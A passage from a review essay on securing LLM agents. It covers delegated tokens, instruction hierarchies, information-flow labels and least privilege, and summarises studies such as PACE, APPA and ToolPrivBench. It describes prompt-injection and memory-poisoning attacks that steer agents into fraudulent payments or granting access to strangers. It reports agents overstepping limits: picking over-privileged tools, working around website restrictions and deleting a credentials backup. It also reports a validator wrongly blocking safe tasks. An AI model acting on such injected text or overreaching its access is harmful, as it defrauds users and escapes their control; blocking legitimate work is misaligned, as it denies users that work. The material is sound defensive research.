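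That second table covers MCP and three toolkits for building agents. The researchers ran a scripted attack through LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three toolkits met any of the eight requirements by default. The toolkits don't claim to be authorization systems, so the result mainly shows what a developer has to add.

The researchers also tested their broker in 2,000 simulated delegations. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment with an ordinary shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with a broker token, which reflects the size of the tasks it had received. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, fast enough to check every call. But the tests involved no live model, and the researchers, who sell a related product, haven't released the broker.

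They report that it also prevents confused deputy attacks. But the broker checks only whether the agent is authorized, so it can stop an attack only when the action falls outside the agent's grant.

### When authority should end

Expiry is the simplest way to end authority, and it works even if everyone forgets about the agent. An example in the token exchange standard uses a token that lasts one minute. But an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the new one can outlast the old. Suppose each token lasts an hour and each agent makes its exchange a minute before its token expires. The first token runs from 9:00 to 10:00, the second from 9:59 to 10:59, and the third from 10:58 to 11:58. The chain lasts nearly three hours, although the user approved only one. The authorization server can make each new token expire when the old one does, but the standard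 doesn't require it.

Withdrawal in the middle of a task has the same weakness. If the accountant cancels the orchestrator's access at 10:30, the finance sub-agent's token may still work, because Jones and colleagues leave it to each system whether a withdrawal also applies to later tokens. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time won't detect the withdrawal; it must also check with the issuer at each call or receive a notice. Even then, cancelling a token can't reverse a payment already sent.

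A sub-agent can also keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. If the orchestrator crashes, the sub-agent's credentials stay valid, and a refresh token may keep renewing them. DelegateGuard's cascading revocation wouldn't help until somebody noticed the crash and revoked the orchestrator's grant. Yet users often want credentials to last this way. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to keep working long after the user has left and describes refresh tokens as an important tool for this. A bank may be unable to distinguish a nightly payment run from an abandoned sub-agent. The authorization server could distinguish them by renewing a token only while a record of the task is open, but somebody would then have to close the record.

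*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, including permissions and credentials. The works concentrate more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing it or giving it up. One danger the review describes is a stored credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

### Reducing rights when an agent upstream is compromised

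Khan and Syed's proposal, Agent-ZTA, deals with a chain in which every credential is still valid but one agent is no longer trustworthy. They separate the rights that an agent received from those it may use at the moment:

E = D ∩ C ∩ K

D is the set of rights delegated along this chain. C is the set of rights the system currently allows for this branch of the work, which may be running normally, under restrictions, or in a "jail" with very few rights. K is the set of rights the policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. Because E is an intersection, a change in any agent's condition cannot give an agent rights outside D.

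In their example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which has permission to read and write. A monitor then reports that A's condition has degraded. Under the policy, writing depends on A's condition but reading doesn't, so C can still read but can't write, even though its token hasn't changed. The system also refuses the write if the report on A is missing or out of date. This might stop some abandoned sub-agents from writing, since a crashed orchestrator may stop producing reports. Problems can also spread up the chain. If C reads hostile content, the system can restrict the branch that depends on C and leave B's other work alone.

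The paper has no experimental evaluation. It has six worked decisions and five properties, most of which follow directly from the formula. Khan and Syed accept that an ordinary policy program could reach the same decisions if someone gave it the condition of every agent in the chain.

The scheme also relies on other software to detect the compromise. In the invoice example, the orchestrator's code and identity are intact, and the only symptom is a request for a payment. The monitoring software would have to detect the problem before the payment went through. But if the monitor is sensitive, a stranger could stop a company's payments by sending it suspicious emails.

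### Chains that cross organisations

Within one company, a single authorization server can issue, narrow and cancel every token. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this first tier singular governance. In the second tier, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. With each tier, more of the controls are outside the control of the company that deployed the agent.

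Suppose the accountant's orchestrator asks a supplier's agent to correct a bill, and that agent calls the supplier's bank. The accountant's company can cancel its token but not the one the supplier's server then issued. The bank may not recognize the company's login server, so that server's signature proves little. Agent-ZTA would need the supplier to announce that its own agent had been compromised, and a business has reasons to delay such an announcement.

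A full chain of names also reveals who works with whom, so some of the variants that Prasad and colleagues propose disclose only part of it. That protects business secrets but makes it harder for the bank to judge the links it can't see. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), another individual draft, proposes a common method for organisations to recognise each other's grants and tell each other when one is withdrawn. Like the other proposals, it helps only if both sides adopt it.

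### How far a signed chain proves what the user wanted

Surapani and colleagues want every important action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three requirements. A signed chain helps most with traceability, because it makes names hard to forge and gives investigators a list of agents to examine. If each issuer enforces narrowing, the chain also shows that no agent passed on more authority than it received.

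But a signature proves only that somebody used a key. In the invoice case, the accountant approved access, the orchestrator delegated the work, and the finance sub-agent called the payment service, so every signature could be genuine. The approval token in Shi and Mou's experiments was also genuine, and it still released the wrong document. The chain can therefore prove no more about the user's wishes than what the user approved at the start.

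| What the accountant approved | What a valid chain shows about a payment of 900 euros |
|---|---|
| Access to the payment service | The accountant let the agent make payments of some kind |
| Payment of bills that are due, to known suppliers, up to 1,000 euros each | The payment is of a kind the accountant wanted, if something reliable checked the supplier and the due date |
| 900 euros to one named account for one invoice | The accountant approved this payment, though a forged invoice may have deceived them |

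Only the last row comes close to proof, but it requires the accountant to look at every bill, which is the work they wanted to delegate.

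## Trust: where an instruction came from and what it may decide

An accountant who lets an agent pay bills of up to 1,000 euros doesn't want to type in every amount, so the agent has to take the amounts from invoices written by outsiders. It must rely on an invoice for how much the company owes, but not for whether, when or to whom the company pays.

People use the word "trust" both for relying on a source without checking it and for letting it direct actions. In the narrower sense, trust means only the first, and the second is authority. A printer's invoice may state the correct amount, but it doesn't authorize payment. An accountant's instruction to pay the printer still has authority even if the accountant misremembers the amount.

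*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group behind HarnessSecurity-Bench), treats trust in authorization and trust in information as separate problems. It also notes that a tamper-evident record can't establish whether a document is true. A perfect record of the invoice's journey would identify the sender, but it wouldn't prove that the printer did the work.

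### How developers rank instructions

Developers train models to give some parts of their input more weight than others, an approach that dates from 2024 and is called the instruction hierarchy. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn to prioritize instructions from higher levels and reject conflicting ones from lower levels. In 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked the platform first, followed by the developer, the user and tools. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the Spec's rule that models must treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information.

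OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. When instructions conflict, the one from the higher authority generally prevails, but many of the Spec's own rules are defaults that rank below user instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, a user can override the model's default against abuse by asking it to mock them.

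Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal (Anthropic, operators and users) and generally gives them trust in that order. The order is explicitly not strict, as He and colleagues note. For instance, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
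|---|---|---|
| Order | OpenAI, developers, users | Anthropic, operators, users, with exceptions |
| Tool results | No authority to instruct by default | Information, not orders |
| Other agents | A reply that arrives as a tool result has no authority by default, and a model may not delegate to get round a restriction | An orchestrator acts as operator or user for its sub-agents, and their replies count as information |

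The two companies therefore agree that the agent may read the invoice but shouldn't obey it. The words "by default" matter, though, because a user can tell an agent to follow the steps in a supplier's letter. The letter then has some authority, and the model has to judge how far that authority extends.

Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

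### Rank depends on position

Instructions are ranked by their position in the model's input, but the words in that position may have come from somewhere else. A model that obeys the ranking more reliably still has this problem. Suppose the orchestrator reads a hostile invoice and then writes a brief telling the finance sub-agent to pay it. The brief doesn't record that the idea of paying came from the invoice.

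He et al. found that handovers between agents can raise the rank of untrusted content, so that a model follows instructions it would otherwise have rejected. Training the model to follow ranks more strictly doesn't help, because it already follows the rank it is given. Either the harness has to pass on the text's true origin, or something outside the model has to check the action without relying on rank.

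### A forged approval in a chain of four agents

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested an outside check of this kind. Their chain has four agents. A Supervisor passes on the task, a Researcher gathers material, a Validator approves or rejects the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Supervisor is a fixed program, and the Researcher and Validator use Google's Gemma 4. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each.

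They tried two attacks. In "memory poisoning", a compromised routine takes the Validator's place and forges an approval. In "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieves a document containing a false claim that somebody has already approved the task. To defend against these attacks, the Executor requires a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and a separate program checks whether a written policy permits the action.

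| Attack | Outside checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Validator's review bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The researchers replaced the Validator themselves, so the 100% bypass rate was expected. The useful result is that a worthless review need not lead to a harmful action. The test recorded no unsafe actions, but the main policy copied the answer key that the researchers used for scoring, so this result only confirms that the program enforced the policy. They repeated the test with a policy written without the answer key and again recorded no unsafe actions, though the same group wrote both that policy and the answer key.

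The false claim of approval caused no unsafe action even with the checks off. Instead it made the Validator suspicious of everything, and about half of the safe tasks failed. A stranger who can't get a company to pay a fake bill might still be able to stop it from paying real ones. The outside checks can't fix this, since they can only withhold an action that the Validator has approved. (The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% is within the Validator's normal variation.)

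Safin and colleagues therefore added an Observer, an extra call to the same model that deletes claims of prior approval before the Validator sees them. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The share of unsafe tasks the Validator approved under attack rose slightly, to 4.2% (3 of 72), but the policy check stopped all three. The planted claim was blatant, so the Observer would probably do worse against a subtler one.

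A smaller test measured the two parts of the defence, the token and the policy check, separately. Against an attacker who held the signing key, the token alone worked no better than no defence, while the policy check alone worked as well as both together. The researchers say that a signature establishes where an instruction came from but doesn't give it permission.

### Two graphs for one decision

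Surapani and colleagues represent permission and provenance as two graphs. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can flow, through documents, memory entries and tool outputs to the places where data leaves the system. A system has to check both graphs at each tool call to determine whether the agent has authority for the action and whether the material that prompted the action is allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

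| Task and proposed payment | Delegation graph | Provenance graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise the invoices": an email asks for a payment | No right to pay | A stranger's email prompted the payment | Refuse |
| "Summarise the invoices": the agent pays a bill on its own initiative | No right to pay | No outsider asked for it | Refuse |
| "Summarise and pay what is due": a known supplier's bill is due | Right to pay | The user decided to pay, and the supplier stated the sum | Allow |
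| "Summarise and pay what is due": an email gives a new account for that supplier | Right to pay | A stranger chose the account | Refuse |

Checking only delegation would give the wrong result for the last row, because the agent does have the right to pay. The overeager agent in the second row could get past a check that looked only at provenance.

The delegation graph is easier to draw than the provenance graph, since somebody has to issue each grant. The provenance graph has a gap where content passes through the model, because nobody can reliably tell, for example, which email led to a proposed payment. Information-flow control handles this gap by assuming everything the model has read may have influenced everything it does afterwards.

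### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control gives data a label and carries the label wherever the data goes. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use a label with two parts:

L = (R, t)

R is the set of people or services that may receive the data, and t is its level of trust, such as "trusted" or the lower level "suspicious". When an agent takes in new material, the program combines the two labels by keeping only the recipients that both permit and the lower of the two trust levels:

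(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose the user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices and pay those that are due. The possible recipients are the accountant, the manager, the supplier and the bank.

| What the agent reads | Label of the new material | Label of the task so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | {accountant, manager, supplier, bank}, trusted | {accountant, manager, supplier, bank}, trusted |
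| The company's list of suppliers | {accountant, manager, bank}, trusted | {accountant, manager, bank}, trusted |
| An invoice from the inbox | {accountant, manager, supplier, bank}, suspicious | {accountant, manager, bank}, suspicious |

The program then checks the label at each sink. Every recipient must be in R, and t must be at least as high as the sink requires:

- A reply to the accountant passes, because the accountant is in R and a summary needs no minimum level of trust.
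- An email to a stranger fails, because the stranger is not in R.
- An email to the supplier also fails, because the agent has read the company's private list and might repeat part of it.
- A payment fails. The bank is in R, but a payment requires "trusted" and the label is now "suspicious".

The program never checks whether the invoice is hostile. It would block the payment even if the hostile text had completely fooled the model.

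Kravchenko and colleagues give an example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. Before the call, the agent hasn't read the ledger, so its current label, L, would permit the email. APPA instead checks the label that the call would produce, L ∧ d, where d is the label the tool's developer has declared for its output. It checks again when the result comes back, because a tool may return something other than what its developer declared.

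The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. If a label lists one recipient too many, the check will allow a leak to that recipient, as with DelegateGuard's permitted destinations.

### When everything becomes untrusted

This check blocks the printer's bill along with the attacker's, as would any rule against payments that depend on outside text. Once the agent reads the first invoice, the label drops to "suspicious" and the agent can't pay anyone for the rest of the task. Researchers call this over-tainting. Reading more documents can't reverse the drop, because combining labels never raises them. With |U| possible recipients and |T| trust levels, a label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times (here, five) and then stays fixed.

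*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the same group as the Li and colleagues who wrote STAC) measured how much this can reduce the work an agent completes. One of PACE's two main checks looks for a path from untrusted or secret material to an unsafe effect. Used alone on a set of AgentDojo tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-27B as the model, this check cut attack success from 37.4% to zero and task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, both attack success and task completion fell to zero.

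Four systems try to keep the protection without paying this price.

In CaMeL (2025), one part of the system plans from the user's request and a separate model handles untrusted data. For example, an agent paying invoices would settle on "read the invoices, extract the details, pay those that are due" before opening any email, so an email could change an amount but couldn't add a step. This design suits tasks whose steps the user can foresee, but works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as when one bug report turns out to depend on another.

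FIDES, also from 2025, labels data for both secrecy and reliability and uses a fixed program to permit or refuse tool calls. It can hide an untrusted value from the planning model. The planner could then pass on the amount from an invoice without reading the text around it, and a quarantined model would answer any questions about that text.

APPA lets the agent read risky material in a disposable branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, and it may return only values in a form that the main agent fixed beforehand. For an invoice, these could be a supplier from the company's list, a whole number of cents up to 100,000 (1,000 euros), and a yes or no for whether the bill is due. A hostile email can't get a new bank account returned, because the form has no field for one, but it could still cause the branch to return the wrong supplier or the full 1,000 euros. Kravchenko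 and colleagues acknowledge this, and the returned values stay untrusted unless the developer has decided otherwise.

PACE records an origin for each detail of a call instead of one label for the whole task. It also derives a right to act from the user's request and limits that right by purpose, resource, budget and duration. No text that the model reads or writes can widen this right. The accountant's request could produce a right to pay listed suppliers up to 1,000 euros each, and PACE would check every proposed payment against that right.

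PACE comes closest to separating belief from authority. In the table above, a single trust level covers the whole task, so an invoice that the agent may trust for the sum also taints the decision to pay. With a separate origin for each value, a policy can accept the sum from the invoice but require the account number to come from the company's list.

### How well the four systems work

Li and colleagues ran several defences on the same models. The table shows AgentDojo, with the most successful group of attacks for each system.

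| Attack success / tasks completed | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100.0% / 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0.0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

Across the study's eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.8% of one set of InjecAgent attacks still succeeded against it. The researchers also searched for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases. They found one that worked in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 11%.

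The figures for rival systems deserve less confidence. CaMeL completed between 0% and 3.75% of tasks on AgentDyn. With the Qwen model, attacks on WASP succeeded 40.5% of the time under FIDES, compared with 19.0% under no defence. FIDES probably didn't fit the benchmark or was set up unsuitably, and the people who ran it were promoting a different system.

Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two set-ups of FIDES that they had configured themselves. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated company workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks, and none of the attacks in 600 runs succeeded. The FIDES set-ups completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. But the FIDES policies had no rules about exact recipients or the required order of steps, both of which Bench-Corp tests, so this is partly a comparison of policies as well as systems.

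The gap was smaller on AgentThreatBench, which other people designed. APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks and again stopped every attack. The simpler FIDES set-up completed 55.8% to 74.2%. It stopped nearly all attacks under normal prompts, but 25.0% to 30.8% succeeded when the prompts encouraged the agent to follow instructions in documents.

The two research teams disagree sharply about how well current models resist AgentDojo attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current models, with no defence, resisted all of its standard attacks. Li and colleagues report that the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that both teams used. The attack texts presumably differ, and percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

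PACE's proofs about blocking paths from untrusted content cover a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the check on the user's authority approves it. On AgentDyn, the path check found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%), so the agent could hardly have worked without this exception.

Most of the system's benefit came from the authority check. By itself, it cut attack success on the AgentDojo subset to zero, and task completion was 64.6%, compared with 13.6% for the path check. It seems better to respond to contact with untrusted text by checking whether the user asked for the action than by refusing it. That check was easier here than it would be in an office because the researchers had written policies for each benchmark in advance. Even with those policies, the full system halved task completion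 on the AgentDyn subset, from 66.7% to 33.3%, though the loss on the complete benchmarks was at most three percentage points.

### Who may lift a label

All these systems need exceptions, and whoever can grant them has real power. The agent is a poor choice to grant them, because the text it has read may be causing it to seek an exception.

APPA keeps the decision outside the model and offers three kinds of exception:

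- A ruling permits one exact call. If the accountant approves 900 euros to the printer, the agent can make that payment, but the label stays "suspicious" and the next payment needs its own ruling.
- A sanitiser produces a clean copy of the data, for example by removing names, and the copy gets a better label under rules that the developer has set.
- A cast assigns a label to data that arrived without one.

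Casts matter because most existing tools have no labels. APPA marks their output as "unknown" and lets the agent continue until it reaches a sink that depends on the missing label. A cast must then supply a label no higher than a ceiling the developer set earlier. If no cast applies, the program blocks the action.

A ruling can come from a fixed rule, a person or another model. A fixed rule is predictable but covers only cases that somebody foresaw. A person may approve whatever appears on the screen, and another model may make mistakes. APPA limits the damage by giving each a mandate, such as payments below a certain sum to listed suppliers. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even a model under an attacker's full control can't get a call through after it fails label checks, unless somebody's mandate covers the exceptions the call needs. An attacker could still get a bad payment approved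 within the mandate, so the amount at risk depends on the mandate's size.

Prudentia, a 2026 system built on FIDES, gives the agent more control. Kravchenko and colleagues say it shows the model the labels and lets it choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person. Another approach avoids some exceptions by estimating which inputs influenced the model's output and passing on only their labels. If the estimate is wrong, hostile text can direct an action whose label is clean.

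Agents complete many more tasks when they have ways to recover from a refusal. When an APPA check fails, APPA gives the agent a list of steps that could clear it, such as getting a manager's approval. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, APPA completed 88% of tasks. Without this advice it completed 35.0%, and without disposable branches 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the two features made APPA more useful without making it less safe in these tests.

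### Labels on stored memory

Information that an agent saves to memory can affect its actions weeks later. Suppose an attacker emails an invoice with a false notice that a printing company has changed banks, and the assistant saves the new account number. When the user asks it to pay the company a month later, the email is no longer in the model's input, and the saved number looks like something the assistant already knew. Zhu and colleagues call memory "a persistent and delayed attack surface" for this reason.

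The remedy is to store the label with the note. If the account number is still labelled "suspicious" when it is retrieved in April, the payment fails its check, as it would have in March. Li and colleagues keep a separate origin for each memory record. PACE also treats anything a memory record supplies as untrusted. This is safe, but it would include the accountant's own standing instruction to pay the printer on the first of the month. To use that instruction, a system would need evidence that the accountant wrote it.

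Many agents condense a long history into a short summary. Under the combining rule, the summary gets the lowest trust level and the shortest recipient list of any of its sources, so one email from a stranger would lower the trust level of a whole month's summary. Storing each fact separately, with its source, avoids this but takes up more space.

In AgentThreatBench's poisoned-memory tasks, caution reduced the number of runs completed. Under normal prompts, APPA completed only 71 of 150 runs, while the simpler FIDES set-up, whose policy did not check what passed from memory to the user, completed all 150. When the prompts encouraged the agent to follow instructions it came across, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded against the same FIDES set-up. The "memory poisoning" in Safin and colleagues' study provides little evidence about stored notes, despite its name, because the researchers replaced the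 Validator outright.

A section of OpenAI's new Model Spec called "consider context carefully" explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants, Newsroom America reports. This makes a memory evidence of the user's wishes, which is reasonable for a note that the accountant prefers short summaries. But if a note says the accountant "approved all payments to the printer", a payment service would need the original grant, because the approval may have covered a single bill or since lapsed, or the note may have come from a hostile invoice.

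## Privilege: how much access a task needs

Least privilege protects a company even when every check on the source of an instruction fails, because an agent can't make a payment if its access doesn't allow it. But it is hard to work out the least access an agent needs. An engineer can read a fixed program's code to see what access it needs, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody has a list at the start of the access it will need.

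*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open bug reports. But a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. A token that can only read the one project would be enough for the summary, but not for the user's next task, repairing a failing build, and the task after that may involve another project.

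Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action outside T, the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request. They concede that T comes from an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers, and that often nobody knows it in advance. The definition is also strict, because an agent that opens the wrong email before it finds the right one has already escalated its privilege.

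### Several smallest grants

Even when the steps are fixed, there may be no single smallest sufficient grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares grants by the operations they allow. Let T now be the set of operations a task needs, and A(F) the set that grant F allows. F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), and smaller than another grant G if A(F) lies strictly inside A(G). Two sufficient grants can overlap without either containing the other.

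For example, an agent that reads a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, could use either of two grants. The first allows 286 operations in 10 services, and 144 of them change something. The second is labeled "read-only" but allows 565 operations in 27 services, and Xu's rule counts 61 of them as changes. A company that mainly fears damage would choose the "read-only" grant, while one that mainly fears leaks might choose the first.

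Xu looked for tasks with more than one minimal grant in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. They made up between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't show how often a working agent encounters such tasks.

Ranking permissions by level can miss large differences in access. Microsoft assigns the same level to two minimal grants for one task, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. Six models that had to choose among grants picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. A benchmark that checks only for minimality would count most of those choices as correct. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves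 the grant, which is reasonable if that person can understand what a grant covering 286 operations allows.

### Five levels of access

A developer can limit access at several levels, and a limit at one level may leave a gap at the next.

| Level | A tight limit for "summarise the invoices" | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Mail tools, no payment tool | A hostile email prompts a payment |
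| Whether this step needs a tool | No more searches once the agent has the invoices | The agent keeps searching the inbox while it writes |
| Arguments of the call | Only messages in the invoice folder | The same mail tool opens a personnel file |
| Data the tool returns | Supplier, amount and due date | Private remarks and hostile text enter the agent's context |
| What a sub-agent receives | The extracted figures | A formatting agent can search the mail |

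Hiding the payment tool is the simplest of these limits, but it doesn't help when the user also wants the agent to pay bills. The system then has to restrict the tool's arguments, which is harder to get right. Ji and colleagues showed this with an attack on CaMeL, the system that plans its steps before it reads any outside text. A homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but hostile text in the message supplied a different ID, so the agent gave access to a stranger.

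Levels of access are hard to separate when an agent has a general command line, because that one tool can do nearly everything. Developers can restrict the environment instead. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a test framework that sets network access, file access and administrator rights each to open, restricted or locked. The restrictions apply to every process on the machine, so an agent can't avoid them by choosing another command. However, they stay the same for every step of the task.

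### One action, two tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, define excess access in relation to the user's request. Their definition covers a skill's actions if they read sensitive data, send data out, run commands or make lasting changes. For an action a and a request p:

Excess(a, p) = not Auth(a, p), or Unnec(a, p)

Auth(a, p) is true if the operation, data source, destination and side effects all fall within the authority the request gives. Unnec(a, p) is true if the skill can run without the action, keep the task's core steps and required effects, and still meet the user's goal.

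One of their examples is a skill for analysing code repositories.

| Action | "Analyse the repository, include details of my machine and sync the report" | "Summarise the risky recent changes locally" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the recent changes | Proper | Proper |
| Collect settings from the machine | Proper | Excessive |
| Send the report to an outside address | Proper | Excessive |

A scanner that labels the whole skill safe or malicious would be wrong for one of these requests.

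The definition has two conditions because an action can meet one and fail the other. If an agent can finish a report only by reading another client's files, reading them is necessary but unauthorized, so the agent should stop. The test for unnecessary actions is less convincing. Suppose an agent checks the account number on an invoice against the company's supplier list before paying. If the invoice is genuine, the payment is the same without the check, so a useful safety check may count as excess unless the evaluator treats it as a core step.

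Removing one thing at a time can also mislead. If a bill's due date appears on both the invoice and the company's ledger, the agent needs only one of them, so removing either one alone makes it look unnecessary. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to the rule files that coding agents read. It removes one permission, reruns the task in a restricted sandbox, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. In the due-date example, this could flag both permissions, even though the developer can't safely remove both.

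Wu and colleagues analysed 68,312 public skills and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. They rewrote skills so that such actions run only when the task calls for them. This cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. Their program generated the test tasks from each skill's structure, so the 9.6% does not estimate how often users run into the problem.

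### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent may also use a powerful tool when one with less access would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task. In one, the user wants to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system. The powerful ones write directly to the database, skip the personnel department or update every company directory at once.

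The first call to an ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. An agent fails the scenario if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of the scenarios, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this result to support their proposal. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%.

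In the better models, most over-privileged choices followed temporary errors. GPT-5.2 made 53 over-privileged choices. It started with a powerful tool in five cases, switched to one after one ordinary tool failed in 13, and switched after two failed in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce such choices. For Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

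Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler remedy. They added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. This lowered the failure rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times had no such effect. On most models, though, the agents mainly tried the ordinary tools once before using a powerful one. ToolPrivBench doesn't count that as a failure, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

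The notes helped more when the researchers also told the agents to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half of the tasks still weren't completed that way, so the notes can't replace a limit the agent is unable to ignore.

No attacker took part in any of these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, also without an attacker present. In a simple case from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked four coding agents to tidy a folder, and three of them deleted an old backup of credentials along with the rubbish. The task required permission to delete files, and no permission setting could have identified which files were rubbish.

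### Predicting permissions from the request

If the right amount of access depends on the task, a system could try to predict that amount from the user's request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports a September test of this idea on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. A small language model read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. The agent then received the predicted permissions that its department was also allowed to have.

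Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, so all 15 together weigh 31. The score is the share of that weight which the system withholds:

share removed = weight of withheld permissions / 31

Limiting access by department alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Adding the prediction raised this to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Permissions set by department leave an agent with far more access than most single tasks need.

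But the score also rises when the system withholds a permission the agent needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The main weakness was false refusals. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one required permission. With the prediction alone, an agent held permissions weighing 4.89 points on average, and only 0.53 of those points came from unnecessary permissions.

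When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the prediction instead of the small model, the share of tasks in which the system withheld a needed permission fell from 21% to 11% at comparable settings, but the average excess rose from 0.63 to 1.12 points. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for enforcing such a system in a company, which required fewer than 10% of tasks to have a missing permission and an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

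Splitting broad permissions may be a better way to close the gap than improving predictions. One permission, reading the database, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive tables. Noyan suggests splitting such permissions so that limits apply to a tool's arguments rather than to the tool as a whole.

An agent that lacks a permission can ask the user for it instead of abandoning the task, and the user will probably say yes. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts (cited in Tu and Tu, 2026, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*).

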